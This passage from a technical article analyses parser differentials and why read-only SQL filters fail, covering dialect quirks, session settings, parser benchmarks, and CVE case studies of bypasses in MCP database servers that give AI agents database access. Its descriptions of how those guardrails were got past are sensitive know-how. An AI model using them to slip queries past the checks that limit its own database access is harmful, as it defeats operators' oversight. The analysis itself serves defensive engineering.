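The first grammar groups the first two numbers in 8 - 3 - 2, giving 3, and the second groups the last two, giving 7. The grammars are equivalent, so an equivalence test would not detect this difference. In SQL, the same kind of disagreement over AND and OR could expose another customer's rows.

For a filter, then, the last row of the table matters more than the second. Theorists call two grammars structurally equivalent if they generate the same texts with trees of the same shape. This is a stronger property than plain equivalence, and yet it is decidable for all context-free grammars, which Ali and Smith call a surprising result. They trace it to work from 1968 and explain the method. Put a pair of new brackets around the right-hand side of every rule, so that each text carries its own tree:

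```
Grammar 1:   [[[8] - 3] - 2]
Grammar 2:   [8 - [3 - [2]]]
```

The two trees are now two different texts, so we can compare them as texts. The bracketed grammars are also deterministic, because the brackets mark where every phrase begins and ends, and equivalence is decidable for deterministic grammars.

Ali and Smith suggest using this test to compare two nearly identical grammars for the same format, but leave that to future work. It would be harder to use on a SQL filter whose parser was developed separately from the database's. Independent parsers tend to build trees that differ in trivial ways, such as giving a parenthesized expression its own level, and the test would report every such difference. The brackets also record only the tree's shape, not the role of each part, although a developer could use a different pair of brackets for each role. A filter needs the two parsers to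 agree on everything its rule examines, and if their grammars are unlike, somebody would first have to define how the trees correspond.

### How the idea of a parser differential developed

Security researchers had already found this problem in network intrusion detectors, programs that look for attacks in the traffic going to other machines. In *Insertion, Evasion and Denial of Service* (1998), Ptacek and Newsham argued that the traffic alone doesn't contain enough information to tell what the receiving machine will do with it. According to Sassaman and colleagues, later research found that the only hope of a fix was to match precisely how each receiving machine reassembles its traffic. A SQL filter that doesn't know a connection's settings has much the same problem. Ptacek and Newsham also observed that a passive detector fails open, meaning that traffic keeps flowing when the detector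 stops working. A filter that all code has to pass through can at least fail closed, so that no code runs if the filter stops working.

Sassaman and colleagues conclude from this history that protecting a weak system with a monitor that imitates its input handling replaces one undecidable problem (recognising bad input) with another (proving that two programs compute the same thing). This seems right for a monitor that tries to follow everything its target might accept. It is less convincing for a filter that accepts a small sublanguage, because the filter has to match the engine only on that sublanguage.

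The idea became well known through a case involving website certificates. A certificate authority checks that a customer controls a website's name, then signs a certificate linking the name to an encryption key, which browsers rely on. In *PKI Layer Cake*, Kaminsky, Sassaman and Patterson (2009) found that software libraries read the name field differently. When a certificate contained several names, one library returned the first, another accepted all of them, and a third accepted only the last. An authority could therefore approve a harmless name while a browser accepted the same certificate for a bank's website. Momot and colleagues count over 20 such disagreements in the paper and credit it with introducing the concept of a parser differential. Ali and Smith found older bugs of the same type, from 2000 and 2003.

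The term covers texts that only one of two parsers accepts and texts that both accept but parse into different structures. Sassaman and colleagues turned the idea into a method in which a researcher gives two implementations the same input in the same state and lists the differences between their parse trees.

The Android "Master Key" bugs closely resemble the filter problem. One component of Android verified the signature on an app's package, and another, written in a different programming language, installed the contents. In one of the bugs, a package could contain two files with the same name. The two components chose different ones, so the phone verified one file and installed the other. In another, the verifier misread a length as a negative number and looked for the data in the wrong place. Momot and colleagues report that the eventual fix included using the same parser on the package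 data for both verification and installation.

The most recent case in Ali and Smith's survey is a 2022 flaw in Zoom's chat feature. Zoom's server and its app exchanged messages in XML, a structured text format, but used different XML parsers. One parser read a certain kind of malformed character as a single character, and the other read it as three. An attacker could use this to send something that the server handled as one message and the recipient's app handled as two. The parsers disagreed about how to decode bytes into characters, a step below XML's grammar, which was not at fault. The fix was to add a missing validity check.

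Ali and Smith traced 18 such examples to their causes. Some were plain programming errors. In others, the parsers disagreed about where a field ends or which of two duplicate entries counts. In still others, the specification was unclear or split over several documents. They chose cases whose cause they could establish from public information, so the collection shows how differentials arise but not how often each cause occurs. Ali's doctoral thesis, *Applications of Language-Theoretic Security Towards System Security* (2025), combines the survey with a way of searching for differentials automatically.

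The survey also exposed weaknesses in the usual model, in which two parsers accept the same valid text and build different trees. Often the text is invalid and both parsers should have rejected it. Sometimes the trees match but the programs interpret them differently. At GitLab, a code-hosting company, a proxy server was supposed to rewrite every file upload before passing it on. The server behind it honoured an optional header that turned another kind of request into an upload, but the proxy ignored that header. Comparing syntax trees would not have revealed the problem. A SQL filter similarly fails to detect when a table name refers to a view.

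### LangSec and the OpenSSL count

Hansen and Patterson's paper and the 2011 report by Sassaman and colleagues are founding works of language-theoretic security, or LangSec. Its adherents treat a program's valid inputs as a formal language, which they want to be as simple as possible and to have an explicit grammar. They also want a dedicated parser to recognise the whole input before the program acts on any of it. Momot and colleagues recommend staying within deterministic context-free languages, mainly because parser equivalence is undecidable beyond them.

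They also list seven bad practices:

- "shotgun parsing", where checks on the input are scattered through the code that already uses it;
- input-handling code with more computing power than the job needs;
- an input language more complex than deterministic context-free;
- different interpretations of the same input language;
- an incomplete specification;
- a field that serves more than one purpose;
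- processing invalid input instead of rejecting it.

To see how much these practices matter, Momot and colleagues reviewed the 47 vulnerabilities reported in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, between January 2015 and June 2016. From each report, they judged whether avoiding one of the seven practices would have prevented the flaw. For example, they blamed shotgun parsing if a separate validation stage would have kept the bad input out. If a specification seemed to permit the library's behaviour both before and after the fix, they called the specification incomplete. They judged 35 of the 47 flaws avoidable, and attributed 13 of those mostly to shotgun parsing and 11 mostly to processing invalid input. The other 12 mostly involved cryptography itself or the timing of simultaneous operations.

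The figure gives some support to the advice to validate input fully before using it. But the figure is a judgement made in hindsight by the people who drew up the list, and it is easier to see that a validation stage would have caught a known flaw than to write one that catches unknown flaws. There is also no comparison with code that followed the advice, which would have had flaws of its own. The count does not test the argument from decidability, because Momot and colleagues attributed none of the 47 vulnerabilities to an overly complex language. Most of the differentials described above do not test it either, because they were caused by duplicate entries, misread numbers and malformed characters, all of which can occur in simple formats.

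### Why a deterministic SQL grammar is not enough

Sassaman and colleagues report that PostgreSQL, MySQL and SQLite all use LR grammars, which are deterministic. They say it is possible to prove the same-reading condition for SQL by writing the filter's parser as an LR grammar too and running the decision procedure.

Such a proof would be useful, but it would not cover the lexer. A SQL parser's grammar describes sequences of tokens, which the lexer has already formed from the characters. If two lexers divide the same characters differently, parsers with identical grammars will receive different tokens. The PostgreSQL encoding flaws of 2006 were of this type, and a comparison of grammars would have missed them.

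A developer could try to include the lexer in the proof by writing its rules as a grammar over characters. That requires a complete set of written rules for both parsers, and many parsers have none. Parser generators let programmers mix ordinary code with the grammar, and the theorem does not cover what that code does. Other parsers are entirely hand-written. Momot and colleagues describe one in the web server Nginx that was designed as a fixed-memory machine, the simplest kind. Its 2,300 lines contained 57 branching statements with 272 single-character cases, and a serious bug in it went unnoticed even though experts had thoroughly understood a very similar bug in another server ten years earlier. Ali and Smith found a program that parsed its input by running a text-search command on it. Applying the theorem to such code requires first working out what language the code accepts, which is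 also undecidable for arbitrary programs.

The theorem also compares two fixed grammars, but a new database release may add syntax. Even within a release, some settings change how the server divides or groups the text, so one server can have several languages. A proof about one of them does not cover the others.

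## How SQL dialects read the same text differently

A filter for SQL has to match one particular engine, because SQL is a family of languages. Every database system supports different parts of the SQL standard and adds its own syntax, as ten Wolde (2026) explains in *DuckDB v2.0*, an article about the parser of an analytics database. Most of the queries in databases' test suites use these additions. An, Mahathevan and Rigger (2026), in *Dialect-Agnostic SQL Parsing via LLM-Based Segmentation*, collected SELECT queries from the test suites of eight databases and tried to parse them with a small grammar based on the 1992 standard. The grammar could parse 63% of MySQL's queries, 37% of PostgreSQL's and 17% of those from SurrealDB, a newer system.

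The security risk comes from text that is valid in two dialects but has a different structure in each. Many other differences between dialects don't create this risk. For example, DuckDB lets a user put the FROM clause before SELECT, and a filter that doesn't know this will reject a harmless query.

### Five or six

This query is about as short as such a text can be:

```sql
SELECT 5--1
```

In most dialects, two hyphens open a comment that runs to the end of the line. The *Comments* page of the Vertica manual gives this as the standard rule, and PostgreSQL follows it too. In `SELECT 5--2`, the lexer discards everything after the 5, so the query returns 5.

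In MySQL, two hyphens open a comment only if they are followed by a space or a control character, such as a tab or a line break. In `5--1`, a digit follows the hyphens, so the lexer produces two minus signs. The query subtracts negative one from five and returns 6.

```
Two hyphens open a comment:

SELECT statement
└─ output:  number 5

MySQL:

SELECT statement
└─ output:  subtraction
            ├─ number 5
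            └─ negation
               └─ number 1
```

MySQL's *'--' as the Start of a Comment* explains the reason for the rule. Suppose a program charges customers by filling an amount into `balance-charge`. A credit of 1 is a charge of -1, so the text becomes `balance--1`. Under the usual comment rule, the statement would set the balance to itself, and the customer would lose the credit without an error message. According to MySQL's *WL#930*, a proposal to adopt the standard comment rule, SQL:2003 later dealt with the ambiguity by making `x--5` illegal as a numeric expression while still allowing `x- -5`, with a space. No developer took on the proposal.

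Both trees are grammatical, so a filter that applies the wrong parsing rule gets no warning that it has failed the same-reading condition. If the filter treats text as a comment but the engine runs it, the filter never checks that text. If the filter treats a comment as code, it may count a restriction that the engine ignores.

Hyphens can also cause the server to receive different text from what the user typed. A user reported to MySQL that one query returned 1 in the command-line client and -1 through Connector/J, the driver for Java programs. The query selected the number 1, with three comment lines above it that each began with three hyphens. The command-line client drops any line that starts with two hyphens before it sends the query, so the server received only the statement selecting 1. Connector/J sent the full text, and the server read the first hyphen on each line as a minus sign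 and the other two as the start of a comment. The three minus signs turned 1 into -1. A filter with a perfect MySQL grammar would still get the command-line case wrong if it checked what the user typed instead of what the server received.

### Comments, quotation marks and backslashes

Here are some equally ordinary queries, with the results that each server gives under its default settings:

| Query | PostgreSQL | MySQL |
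|---|---|---|
| `SELECT 5 # 1` | 4 | 5 |
| `SELECT "hello"` | error: no such column | hello |
| `SELECT 'disappearing\ backslash'` | disappearing\ backslash | disappearing backslash |
| `SELECT 'foo' 'bar'` | syntax error | foobar |

The character # opens a comment in MySQL, but in PostgreSQL it is an operator that compares two numbers bit by bit. The SQL standard allows one /* */ comment inside another, and Vertica supports this, but Feldera, a system for running queries on changing data, does not, according to its manual. When comments are nested, Feldera ends the comment at the first closing mark and Vertica at the second, so the text between the two marks is code in Feldera and part of the comment in Vertica. MySQL also runs the contents of one special form of comment, so that programmers can include MySQL features in a query meant for several databases. A filter therefore has to choose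 a dialect before it can strip out comments.

SQL dialects differ in which quotation marks they use to separate names from data. The earlier query about thefts in Chicago has the condition `"CRIME_TYPE" = 'THEFT' AND "YEAR" = 2020`, which in PostgreSQL selects the thefts of 2020. MySQL treats double-quoted text as a string by default, as the examples in MySQL's *Language Structure* show, so it would compare the word CRIME_TYPE with the word THEFT and return 0 because they differ. A filter that limits which columns a query may use would find two columns under PostgreSQL's rules and none under MySQL's. Spark SQL accepts backticks around names, and TSQL, the dialect of Microsoft's SQL Server, accepts square brackets.

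SQL dialects differ on whether a backslash can escape a quotation mark, which affects where a string ends. An old PostgreSQL manual offers `'Dianne\'s horse'` as a way to write an apostrophe inside a string, because the backslash then made the next quotation mark part of the text. In current versions the backslash is an ordinary character, so the string ends just after it and the rest of the line is a syntax error. MySQL still reads the whole line as one string. The error protects the user here, but filter designers can't rely on there always being one. When two lexers end a string at different points, one may treat the text that follows as code and the other as data.

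Crunchy Data's *Lexical Structure*, a copy of a chapter from the PostgreSQL 17 manual, describes two more ways to write strings in PostgreSQL. An E before the opening quote turns backslash escapes back on for that string. Pairs of dollar signs can replace the quotes, as in `$$Dianne's horse$$`. A lexer without this rule would treat the apostrophe as the start of a string.

A line break can change how a query is parsed. PostgreSQL joins `'foo'` and `'bar'` into one string if they are on separate lines, as the standard requires, but rejects them on the same line. A program that puts a query on a single line can therefore make it invalid. It can also turn the code after a `--` comment into part of the comment. If this reformatting happens after the safety check, the engine may run a different query from the one the filter checked.

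The SQL standard folds unquoted names to upper case, but PostgreSQL folds them to lower case. PostgreSQL therefore treats FOO, foo and "foo" as the same name, while "Foo" and "FOO" are different from that name and from each other. It also cuts names to 63 bytes in an ordinary build and allows characters in quoted names to be written as code numbers. A rule about tables has to apply the engine's own conversions before comparing names, which is hard to do by searching the raw text.

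### The same words in a different structure

Even when two lexers produce the same tokens, the parsers may arrange them differently. Keywords and names look alike, according to Crunchy Data's chapter, so nobody can tell them apart without knowing the language. An and colleagues give the example of OPTION, which can be a column name in PostgreSQL but begins a clause with hints about how to run the query in TSQL. Without knowledge of the dialect, a parser can't determine whether the word belongs to the condition before it or starts a new clause.

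An operator's meaning and precedence can differ between dialects. In PostgreSQL and standard SQL, `||` joins text, so `SELECT '20' || '20'` returns 2020. In MySQL's default mode, `||` means OR, so MySQL converts both strings to the number 20, treats nonzero numbers as true, and returns 1. OR also has lower precedence than the joining operator. In a WHERE clause, PostgreSQL joins the text before comparing it, while MySQL compares first and treats the text after `||` as a separate condition, so the query can return more rows. This matters for any filter that checks whether a query is limited to one customer's rows.

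Many databases accept several statements separated by semicolons. The PostgreSQL manual's first example of valid input is a SELECT, an UPDATE and an INSERT in a row. PostgreSQL runs all three if they arrive in a plain query message, but its protocol for prepared statements allows only one statement at a time. MySQL accepts several only if the client has enabled this. A filter that parses only the first statement leaves the others unchecked, though the server may run them. sqldbagent avoids this mismatch by allowing only one statement per query.

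Sometimes the filter and the engine agree on the tree and the rule is at fault. A WITH clause lets a query define a temporary result and use it by name:

```sql
WITH thefts AS (
  SELECT * FROM crime_incidents WHERE "CRIME_TYPE" = 'THEFT'
)
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM thefts;
```

In MySQL, the part of a WITH clause in brackets must be a query. PostgreSQL also allows an INSERT, UPDATE or DELETE there, so a statement whose outer part is a SELECT can delete old records and list them in one step. A rule that checks only the outer statement is therefore enough for this clause in MySQL but not in PostgreSQL, even if the filter uses PostgreSQL's own parser. PostgreSQL also has SELECT INTO, which creates a new table and fills it with the result. In functions written in PostgreSQL's procedural language, the same form stores the result in a variable.

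SQL grammars also change between versions. PostgreSQL 19 adds a REPACK command, which reorganises a table on disk, and a WAIT command. A denylist written for version 18 contains neither, but an allowlist would reject both until someone reviewed and approved them.

DuckDB has made a larger change. Its first version, in 2018, used a parser derived from PostgreSQL's, and version 2.0 replaces it with one based on a parsing expression grammar. Such a parser tries alternatives in order and takes the first that matches, so two grammars that differ only in that order can parse the same text differently. The theorem about comparing deterministic grammars does not cover parsing expression grammars. Ten Wolde stresses that the dialect is meant to stay the same. But extensions can add syntax to the new parser while the database is running, so a filter's author would need to know which extensions each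 database has loaded.

### Settings that change the reading

The results in the table above hold for the default settings. In MySQL, a setting called sql_mode contains a list of switches, and several of them affect how the server reads text:

- ANSI_QUOTES makes double quotes mark names, as in PostgreSQL.
- NO_BACKSLASH_ESCAPES makes the backslash an ordinary character.
- PIPES_AS_CONCAT makes two vertical bars join text.

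Each connection can have its own sql_mode, so on one server the theft query can count thefts for one user and return 0 for another. A combined mode called ANSI switches on the first and third of these modes. It does not make MySQL follow the standard fully, and MySQL has received a request to make the mode enforce standard comments too.

PostgreSQL had a similar setting for 15 years after changing its default. When standard_conforming_strings is off, the server recognises backslash escapes in ordinary strings, and when it is on, only in strings marked with an E. It has been on by default since version 9.1, but a connection could still turn it off. In December 2025 Lane, one of PostgreSQL's main developers, proposed removing that option in *Can we remove support for standard_conforming_strings = off yet?* (Lane, 2025). Lane called the setting a security hazard, because a program that escapes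 strings for one setting is at great risk of SQL injection if the server uses the other. Lane also cited a rule in PostgreSQL's source code that parsing must not depend on settings that can change. The grammar followed this rule but the lexer did not, which Lane described as "broken and dangerous".

Nobody objected to the change, and a developer who looked for people still using the old setting found only problem reports from about five years earlier. Lane committed the change in January 2026, and version 19, which PostgreSQL (2026) released on 19 November, forces the setting on. The difficulty remains on older servers. PostgreSQL (2026) ended support for version 14 that same month, but versions 15 to 18 are supported and still allow the setting to be turned off.

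The change also shows how a mismatch can do damage without an attacker. A backup from a server with the setting off starts with a command to turn it off, and the strings that follow are written for that setting. Version 19 rejects the command with an error but can carry on with the rest, reading every string by the other rule. Shaik (2026), in *Doc*, a proposed addition to the manual, warns that backups made of INSERT statements may therefore restore incorrect data. Backups in PostgreSQL's usual COPY format restore correctly despite the error.

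PostgreSQL accepts strings that specify characters by code number only when standard_conforming_strings is on. When the setting is off, the server rejects these strings with an error because, according to the version 17 manual, programs that parse SQL outside the server could misread them in ways that allow SQL injection.

The same-reading condition has to hold for every session state in scope, so an operator must either keep these settings fixed or give the filter their current values. If the filter accepts a statement that changes a setting, the server may read the next statement differently from the filter. An adequate rule must therefore also forbid changes to settings that affect reading, whether a statement makes them directly or through a function call.

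Some settings change what a query refers to without changing its parse tree. PostgreSQL's search_path lists the schemas the server searches when a query names a table without its schema. With a different search_path, crime_incidents could refer to a different table. Any filter that approves tables by their short names may therefore fail the adequate-rule condition.

### Why a SELECT may do more than read

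Accepting only queries that begin with SELECT does not reliably enforce read-only access. This check rejects DuckDB's FROM-first queries, which only read data, and accepts SELECT queries that call functions, which can do much more than read.

Here is a routine example from PostgreSQL, where a sequence is a counter that hands out numbers for new records:

```sql
SELECT nextval('case_number_seq');
```

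The query returns the next case number and advances the counter, so running it twice gives two different answers. Its parse tree is a SELECT statement with one function call, the same shape as a query that rounds a number. Database administrators use functions like this for maintenance. For example, pg_clear_extended_stats, added in PostgreSQL 19, deletes statistics that the planner uses to choose a fast plan. Users with the right permissions can also write their own functions that delete or update rows, and can give them any name.

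Even if the filter parses the query correctly, its rule may be inadequate. The allowlist of functions that sql-guardrail offers solves most of this problem, but it may miss functions that a query uses without naming them. A view can contain function calls that don't appear in the query. PostgreSQL also runs a function for each operator and for many conversions between data types, and users can define new operators and conversions. The built-in operators are harmless, so this matters mainly on databases where somebody has added others.

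The meaning of "only reads" is also less clear than it seems. In PostgreSQL 19, an ordinary scan of a table can update the server's record of which parts of the table need no further clean-up. Previously, only maintenance commands and one form of bulk loading did that. A policy that forbade every write to disk would therefore forbid reading the table, so the policy has to specify which effects it forbids. Version 19 also changed what PostgreSQL allows in a read-only transaction. Before that, a transaction that a client had declared read-only could still modify rows on other servers reached through an extension called postgres_fdw.

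### How well general-purpose parsers cover real dialects

Many databases don't offer their parser as a separate package, so a filter's author often has to use a general-purpose one. An and colleagues measured how well such parsers work. They took 9,051 SELECT queries from the test suites of eight databases, after removing those that a parser for the query's own dialect rejected. To remove near-duplicates, they kept only the longest query with each set of keywords.

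They tested four kinds of parser. The first, pglast, is the official PostgreSQL parser, packaged for Python. The second, SQLGlot, is the library that sqldbagent uses. It covers more than 30 dialects, and they ran it both in its general mode and, where possible, with the dialect specified. The third was a language model, GPT-4.1, which they prompted to write the syntax tree directly. The fourth was their own system, SQLFlex, which applies a small standard grammar and uses GPT-4.1 to divide up whatever the grammar can't handle.

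A query passed if a parser could turn it into a tree, print the tree as SQL, and get the same SQL again after repeating both steps. The table gives the percentage of queries that passed:

| Test suite | Queries | pglast | SQLGlot, general | SQLGlot, dialect specified | GPT-4.1 alone | SQLFlex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DuckDB | 2,092 | 72.4 | 93.0 | 93.9 | 51.5 | 95.9 |
| PostgreSQL | 1,207 | 100.0 | 86.7 | 88.0 | 49.3 | 96.9 |
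| MySQL | 1,039 | 76.4 | 86.9 | 97.4 | 66.4 | 99.4 |
| ClickHouse | 2,485 | 47.0 | 68.6 | 94.0 | 32.3 | 94.7 |
| H2 | 358 | 81.0 | 94.7 | – | 56.2 | 97.9 |
| CockroachDB | 1,369 | 70.0 | 70.9 | – | 43.5 | 95.1 |
| Cassandra | 150 | 74.0 | 76.0 | – | 60.0 | 100.0 |
| SurrealDB | 351 | 32.8 | 38.5 | – | 27.4 | 91.6 |

An engine's own parser did best on its own dialect and poorly on others. pglast failed on more than a quarter of DuckDB queries, even though DuckDB's parser descends from PostgreSQL's. Specifying the dialect helped SQLGlot a lot on ClickHouse but very little on PostgreSQL, where it still failed on 12% of queries.

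These figures probably understate how often SQLGlot would parse the queries that models write, since test suites contain many rare features. The study also used version 25.22.0, and SQLGlot had reached 30.35.0 by November 2026. But for a filter, a failure to parse is the less serious error.

The test can't detect a parser that makes the same mistake every time, because An and colleagues allowed pglast and SQLGlot to change the query on the first printing as long as the second printing matched the first. Suppose a MySQL user gives pglast the query `SELECT 5--1`. It discards `--1` as a comment and prints `SELECT 5`. When it parses and prints that, the result is the same, so the query passes, although MySQL would have returned 6. An and colleagues acknowledge that passing the test is necessary for correct parsing but that the test doesn't reliably reveal wrong trees.

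A second measurement is more relevant to filters. An and colleagues compared specific details of the parse trees for the PostgreSQL queries, treating the official parser's trees as correct. SQLGlot, set to PostgreSQL, matched the official parser on table names for 79.4% of queries, on column names for 88.4% and on operator precedence for 84.3%. SQLFlex scored 94.9%, 98.1% and 94.2%. SQLGlot passed the printing test on 88.0% of these queries, so at least 8% of them passed that test even though their table names didn't match. Some of these mismatches may be two ways of recording the same thing, and An and colleagues call the measure a best effort. But a filter with an allowlist of tables depends on correct table names, and its author would be too confident in the parser if they relied on the printing test.

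SQLFlex has the best scores on every dialect except PostgreSQL, but its mistakes are awkward for a filter. In CockroachDB, a table name can be followed by an @ sign and the name of the index to use. SQLFlex sometimes read the table name as a schema and the index name as a table. It also read a column called Count as a call to the function COUNT, and mistook a conversion to a number type for a column. A grammar that lacked these features would have stopped with an error, whereas the language model made a reasonable guess. An and colleagues leave for future work any uses where correctness is critical. Models newer than GPT-4.1 would presumably guess better, but a filter would still have no grammar to check their guesses against.

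### What a lenient parser does with text it does not know

A parser that reaches unknown syntax can fail, skip the part it doesn't recognise, or keep it in the tree as a block of text with no inner structure. Code editors often skip it so that one typing error doesn't spoil the display of a whole file. According to An and colleagues, SQLess, a tool that shortens queries which trigger database bugs, adds the unknown words to the tree without recording what they mean. SQLess can always print the original query from the tree, but its own rules often can't interpret the tree.

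SQLGlot rejects queries in which it detects a syntax error, such as a missing bracket. For some statements it doesn't model, it logs a warning and stores the text in a Command node. Its documentation calls the parser "intentionally lenient" and SQLGlot "a transpiler, not a validator", meaning it translates queries between dialects and may accept some that a real engine would reject. If the target dialect lacks a feature, SQLGlot by default warns and translates as best it can, though developers can make it raise an error instead. In the documentation's example, it drops the accuracy setting from an approximate count because the target, Hive, has no such setting.

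These choices are sensible for a translation tool. Someone moving thousands of queries to a new database would rather have most of them translated, with warnings about the rest, than have the program stop at the first unfamiliar clause. If a translation is wrong, the new database will often reject it, or a user will notice the odd result.

A filter has no second chance, because the engine runs the query as soon as the filter accepts it. If the parser skips a clause, the rule approves an incomplete tree, and the same-reading condition fails. If the parser keeps the clause as a block of text, the outcome depends on the rule. An allowlist of node types will reject the block unless its type is listed. A denylist will accept it, because a forbidden operation inside the block doesn't appear as its own node. Logging a warning doesn't change what the filter decides. Only a parser that fails on the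 clause makes rejection the default, though this also blocks some legitimate queries.

A parser can also be lenient in its choice of dialect. If the developer doesn't specify one, SQLGlot uses its own dialect, which is designed to include all the others. A parser library from Apache has a similar generic dialect, which accepts anything the other dialects accept unless it is ambiguous. But `SELECT 5--1` means different things in different dialects, and a combined dialect can give it only one parse tree. According to SQLGlot's documentation, developers should always pass the dialect when they know it, as sqldbagent does.

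## Read-only SQL filters that failed

Between 2024 and 2026, researchers found ways past the read-only filters of several database tools. Most of these tools are MCP servers, but one, Apache Superset, takes queries that people write. Each flaw has a number in CVE, a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The four conditions for soundness don't appear in the advisories, so the last column of this table is an interpretation of what the advisories describe.

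| Product | CVE number | Affected versions | Fixed in | Condition that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Labs MySQL MCP server | 2026-85788 | up to 1.0.21 | 1.0.23 | same reading |
| ProxySQL's MCP tool | 2026-48774 | 4.0.6 to 4.0.8 | 4.0.9 | same reading |
| Apache Doris MCP server | 2025-66335 | 0.1.0 until 0.6.1 | 0.6.1 | same text |
| Apache Doris MCP server | 2025-66336 | 0.1.0 until 0.6.1 | 0.6.1 | same text, perhaps no other path |
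| Postgres MCP Pro | 2026-85620 | up to 0.3.0 | no release by 5 September 2026 | adequate rule |
| AWS Labs Postgres MCP server | 2026-85787, 2026-87911 | before 1.1.7 | 1.1.7 | mainly adequate rule |
| Apache Superset | 2024-55633 | before 4.1.0 | 4.1.0 | unclear |
| Apache Superset | 2026-23984 | before 6.0.0 | 6.0.0 | unclear |

### A comment where the filter expected a space

In read-only mode, the open-source MySQL MCP server from Amazon's AWS Labs searches each query for patterns that indicate a forbidden operation. According to the CVE record, reproduced in Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-85788* (2026), the pattern engine did not treat comments inside a query as white space, but MySQL does. If a query had a comment where the pattern expected a space, the pattern didn't match, and the filter could accept a statement it should have blocked, including one that read or wrote files.

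The filter and MySQL split the query into words differently. The CVE record classes the flaw as an "incomplete list of disallowed inputs", but the list apparently did cover the operation. The filter failed to recognise it when the query contained a comment. A developer who took the label literally would add entries to the list, and every new entry with a space in it would have the same weakness.

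AWS's *CVE-2026-85788* (2026) tells users to upgrade to version 1.0.23 but doesn't describe the change. It also calls read-only mode a best-effort safeguard and the database user's permissions the effective boundary. A general remedy is to split the query into tokens by MySQL's rules before checking for forbidden operations. A filter that strips out comments first would still need all of MySQL's rules for comments, including the rule about two hyphens and the rules for special comments whose contents MySQL runs.

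### One statement checked, several run

ProxySQL, a program that sits between applications and their MySQL or PostgreSQL databases, has an MCP tool for read-only queries. In *CVE-2026-48774*, Sawicki describes how the tool checked MySQL queries. The tool converted the whole query to capitals, rejected it if it contained any string from a fixed list of dangerous ones, and accepted it if it began with an allowed word such as SELECT.

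Checking only the first word works only if the text is a single statement. But ProxySQL itself opened its connections with MySQL's option for multiple statements turned on, so MySQL also ran the later statements, which the filter hadn't checked. The option is part of the session state, and treating the text as one statement was wrong for connections that had it on.

The denylist did cover the whole text, so it would have caught a listed operation in a later statement. But OSV's *CVE-2026-48774* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, names several kinds of MySQL statement that have side effects and weren't on the list. The reported bypass needed both the option and the incomplete denylist. With the option off, MySQL would have rejected the combined text as a syntax error, and a longer denylist would have stopped the statement Sawicki used. Turning the option off is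 the better repair because it doesn't require listing every harmful statement.

Sawicki tested the flaw on three official releases by following a SELECT with a statement that renames a table. Each time, the tool reported only that the SELECT had succeeded, but the rename had also run. The tool had kept only the first result and returned the connection to a shared pool with other results unread, so the next query failed. To an operator who saw only the tool's replies, this would have looked like a normal read followed by a puzzling connection error.

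Sawicki lists the affected versions as 4.0.6 to 4.0.8, while the official CVE record at MITRE (2026) lists 3.0.6 to 3.0.8. ProxySQL (2026) explains in its release notes for version 3.0.9 that only 4.0 builds include the MCP code. The flaw therefore presumably affected only operators of 4.0 releases, although the 3.0 series contained the same source code.

Sawicki recommended that the developers stop enabling multiple statements for this tool and use a parser to classify every statement in the text. OSV lists both the read-only check and the code that opens connections among the functions associated with the fix, so the developers seem to have changed both. Sawicki considers each of the original design choices understandable on its own. A developer reviewing only the filter, or only the connection code, could easily have missed the problem. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study*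 (2025) describes a comparable gap in Anthropic's now-archived reference server for PostgreSQL.

### A database name that became part of the query

Apache Doris is a database for analysing large amounts of data quickly. Its MCP server has a security manager that checks the user's identity, assigns a clearance level and validates queries. Researchers at Akamai, a cloud and security company, found that the server's function for running queries takes a database name as a separate value from the query. The server put this name in front of the query and sent the combined text to Doris without validating the name.

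The developers apparently assumed that this value would always be a name. If it contained SQL instead, Doris ran that SQL along with the query. This breaks the same-text condition, because checking only the query is little help in judging a longer text that contains it. Akamai also found that the validator checked only the first part of a query. A filter with that fault is unsound even if nothing changes the query after the check.

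Su and Wassermann's definition of an injection attack works well here, though it has little use when a model writes the whole query. The developers had fixed where the database name would go, and a permitted value should fill exactly one name node in the syntax tree. Prepared statements would not have solved the problem directly, because their placeholders stand for values, not database or table names. The server could instead reject any name not on a list of existing databases. It could also run its check on the final query text, immediately before sending it.

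*CVE-2025-66335* (Chen, 2026), Apache's notice about the flaw, confirms that version 0.6.1 fixes it but doesn't explain how. Akamai contacted Apache on 27 November 2025 and dates the patch to 30 December. Apache posted the notice to a security mailing list in April 2026, so users had more than three months to upgrade before then.

In June 2026, Apache published a related flaw in the same server. *CVE-2025-66336* (Kirs, 2026) describes how the server also inserted a database name directly into a query for metadata (information about the database's own tables and structure), then ran the query without passing along the caller's authorisation. The inserted name is another same-text failure. The missing authorisation looks more like a failure of the no-other-path condition, since a request could reach the database by a route that skipped part of the access control. A tool that only describes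 tables still needs a filter, because it can send SQL to the engine just as the query tool does.

### The right tree and an incomplete rule

Postgres MCP Pro, an open-source server from Crystal DBA, has a restricted mode for giving an AI agent access to a database. It parses each query into a syntax tree, checks function names against an allowlist, and runs the query in a read-only transaction, which is much more careful than searching for forbidden words. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-85620* (2026), however, the filter did not check function names in one kind of node in the tree, so a query could use such a node to call functions that read files on the database server.

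The read-only transaction doesn't stop this, because reading a file changes nothing in the database. The query succeeds only if the database account has permission to read those files.

OSV's entry uses the PostgreSQL parser's name for the unchecked node, which suggests that the filter used PostgreSQL's grammar, probably through pglast, the Python package of the official parser. If so, the filter and the database parsed the query the same way, and the same-reading condition held for the syntax tree. The filter failed because its rule didn't check everything in that tree that could have a forbidden effect. Sharing a parser with the engine is therefore not enough to make a filter sound.

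The case also shows a limit of allowlists. An allowlist of functions blocks an unlisted function only if the filter looks up its name, and here the filter never did. The direct fix is to apply the check wherever a function call can occur. A more durable fix would be to reject every kind of node until someone has written a rule for its contents, so that a forgotten check leads to a rejected query, which a user can report, rather than a leak.

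Callahan (2026) reported in *Postgres MCP Pro Restricted-Mode Bypass Exposes the Gap in AI Database Security* that, as of 5 September, Postgres MCP Pro had no release after 0.3.0 and a fix was still under review. A researcher had reported the flaw on 6 June, almost three months before the CVE entry appeared.

A parse tree can also be correct and still omit the harmful code. *MCP database servers' "read-only mode" is a string check* reviews the source code of three servers and finds only one with what it describes as the correct architecture, a filter that parses queries with pglast. That server still had a gap involving stored procedures, which are programs saved in the database. When a query calls a stored procedure, the query's tree contains the call but not the procedure's code. PostgreSQL can run that code with the permissions of the procedure's owner instead of the caller's.

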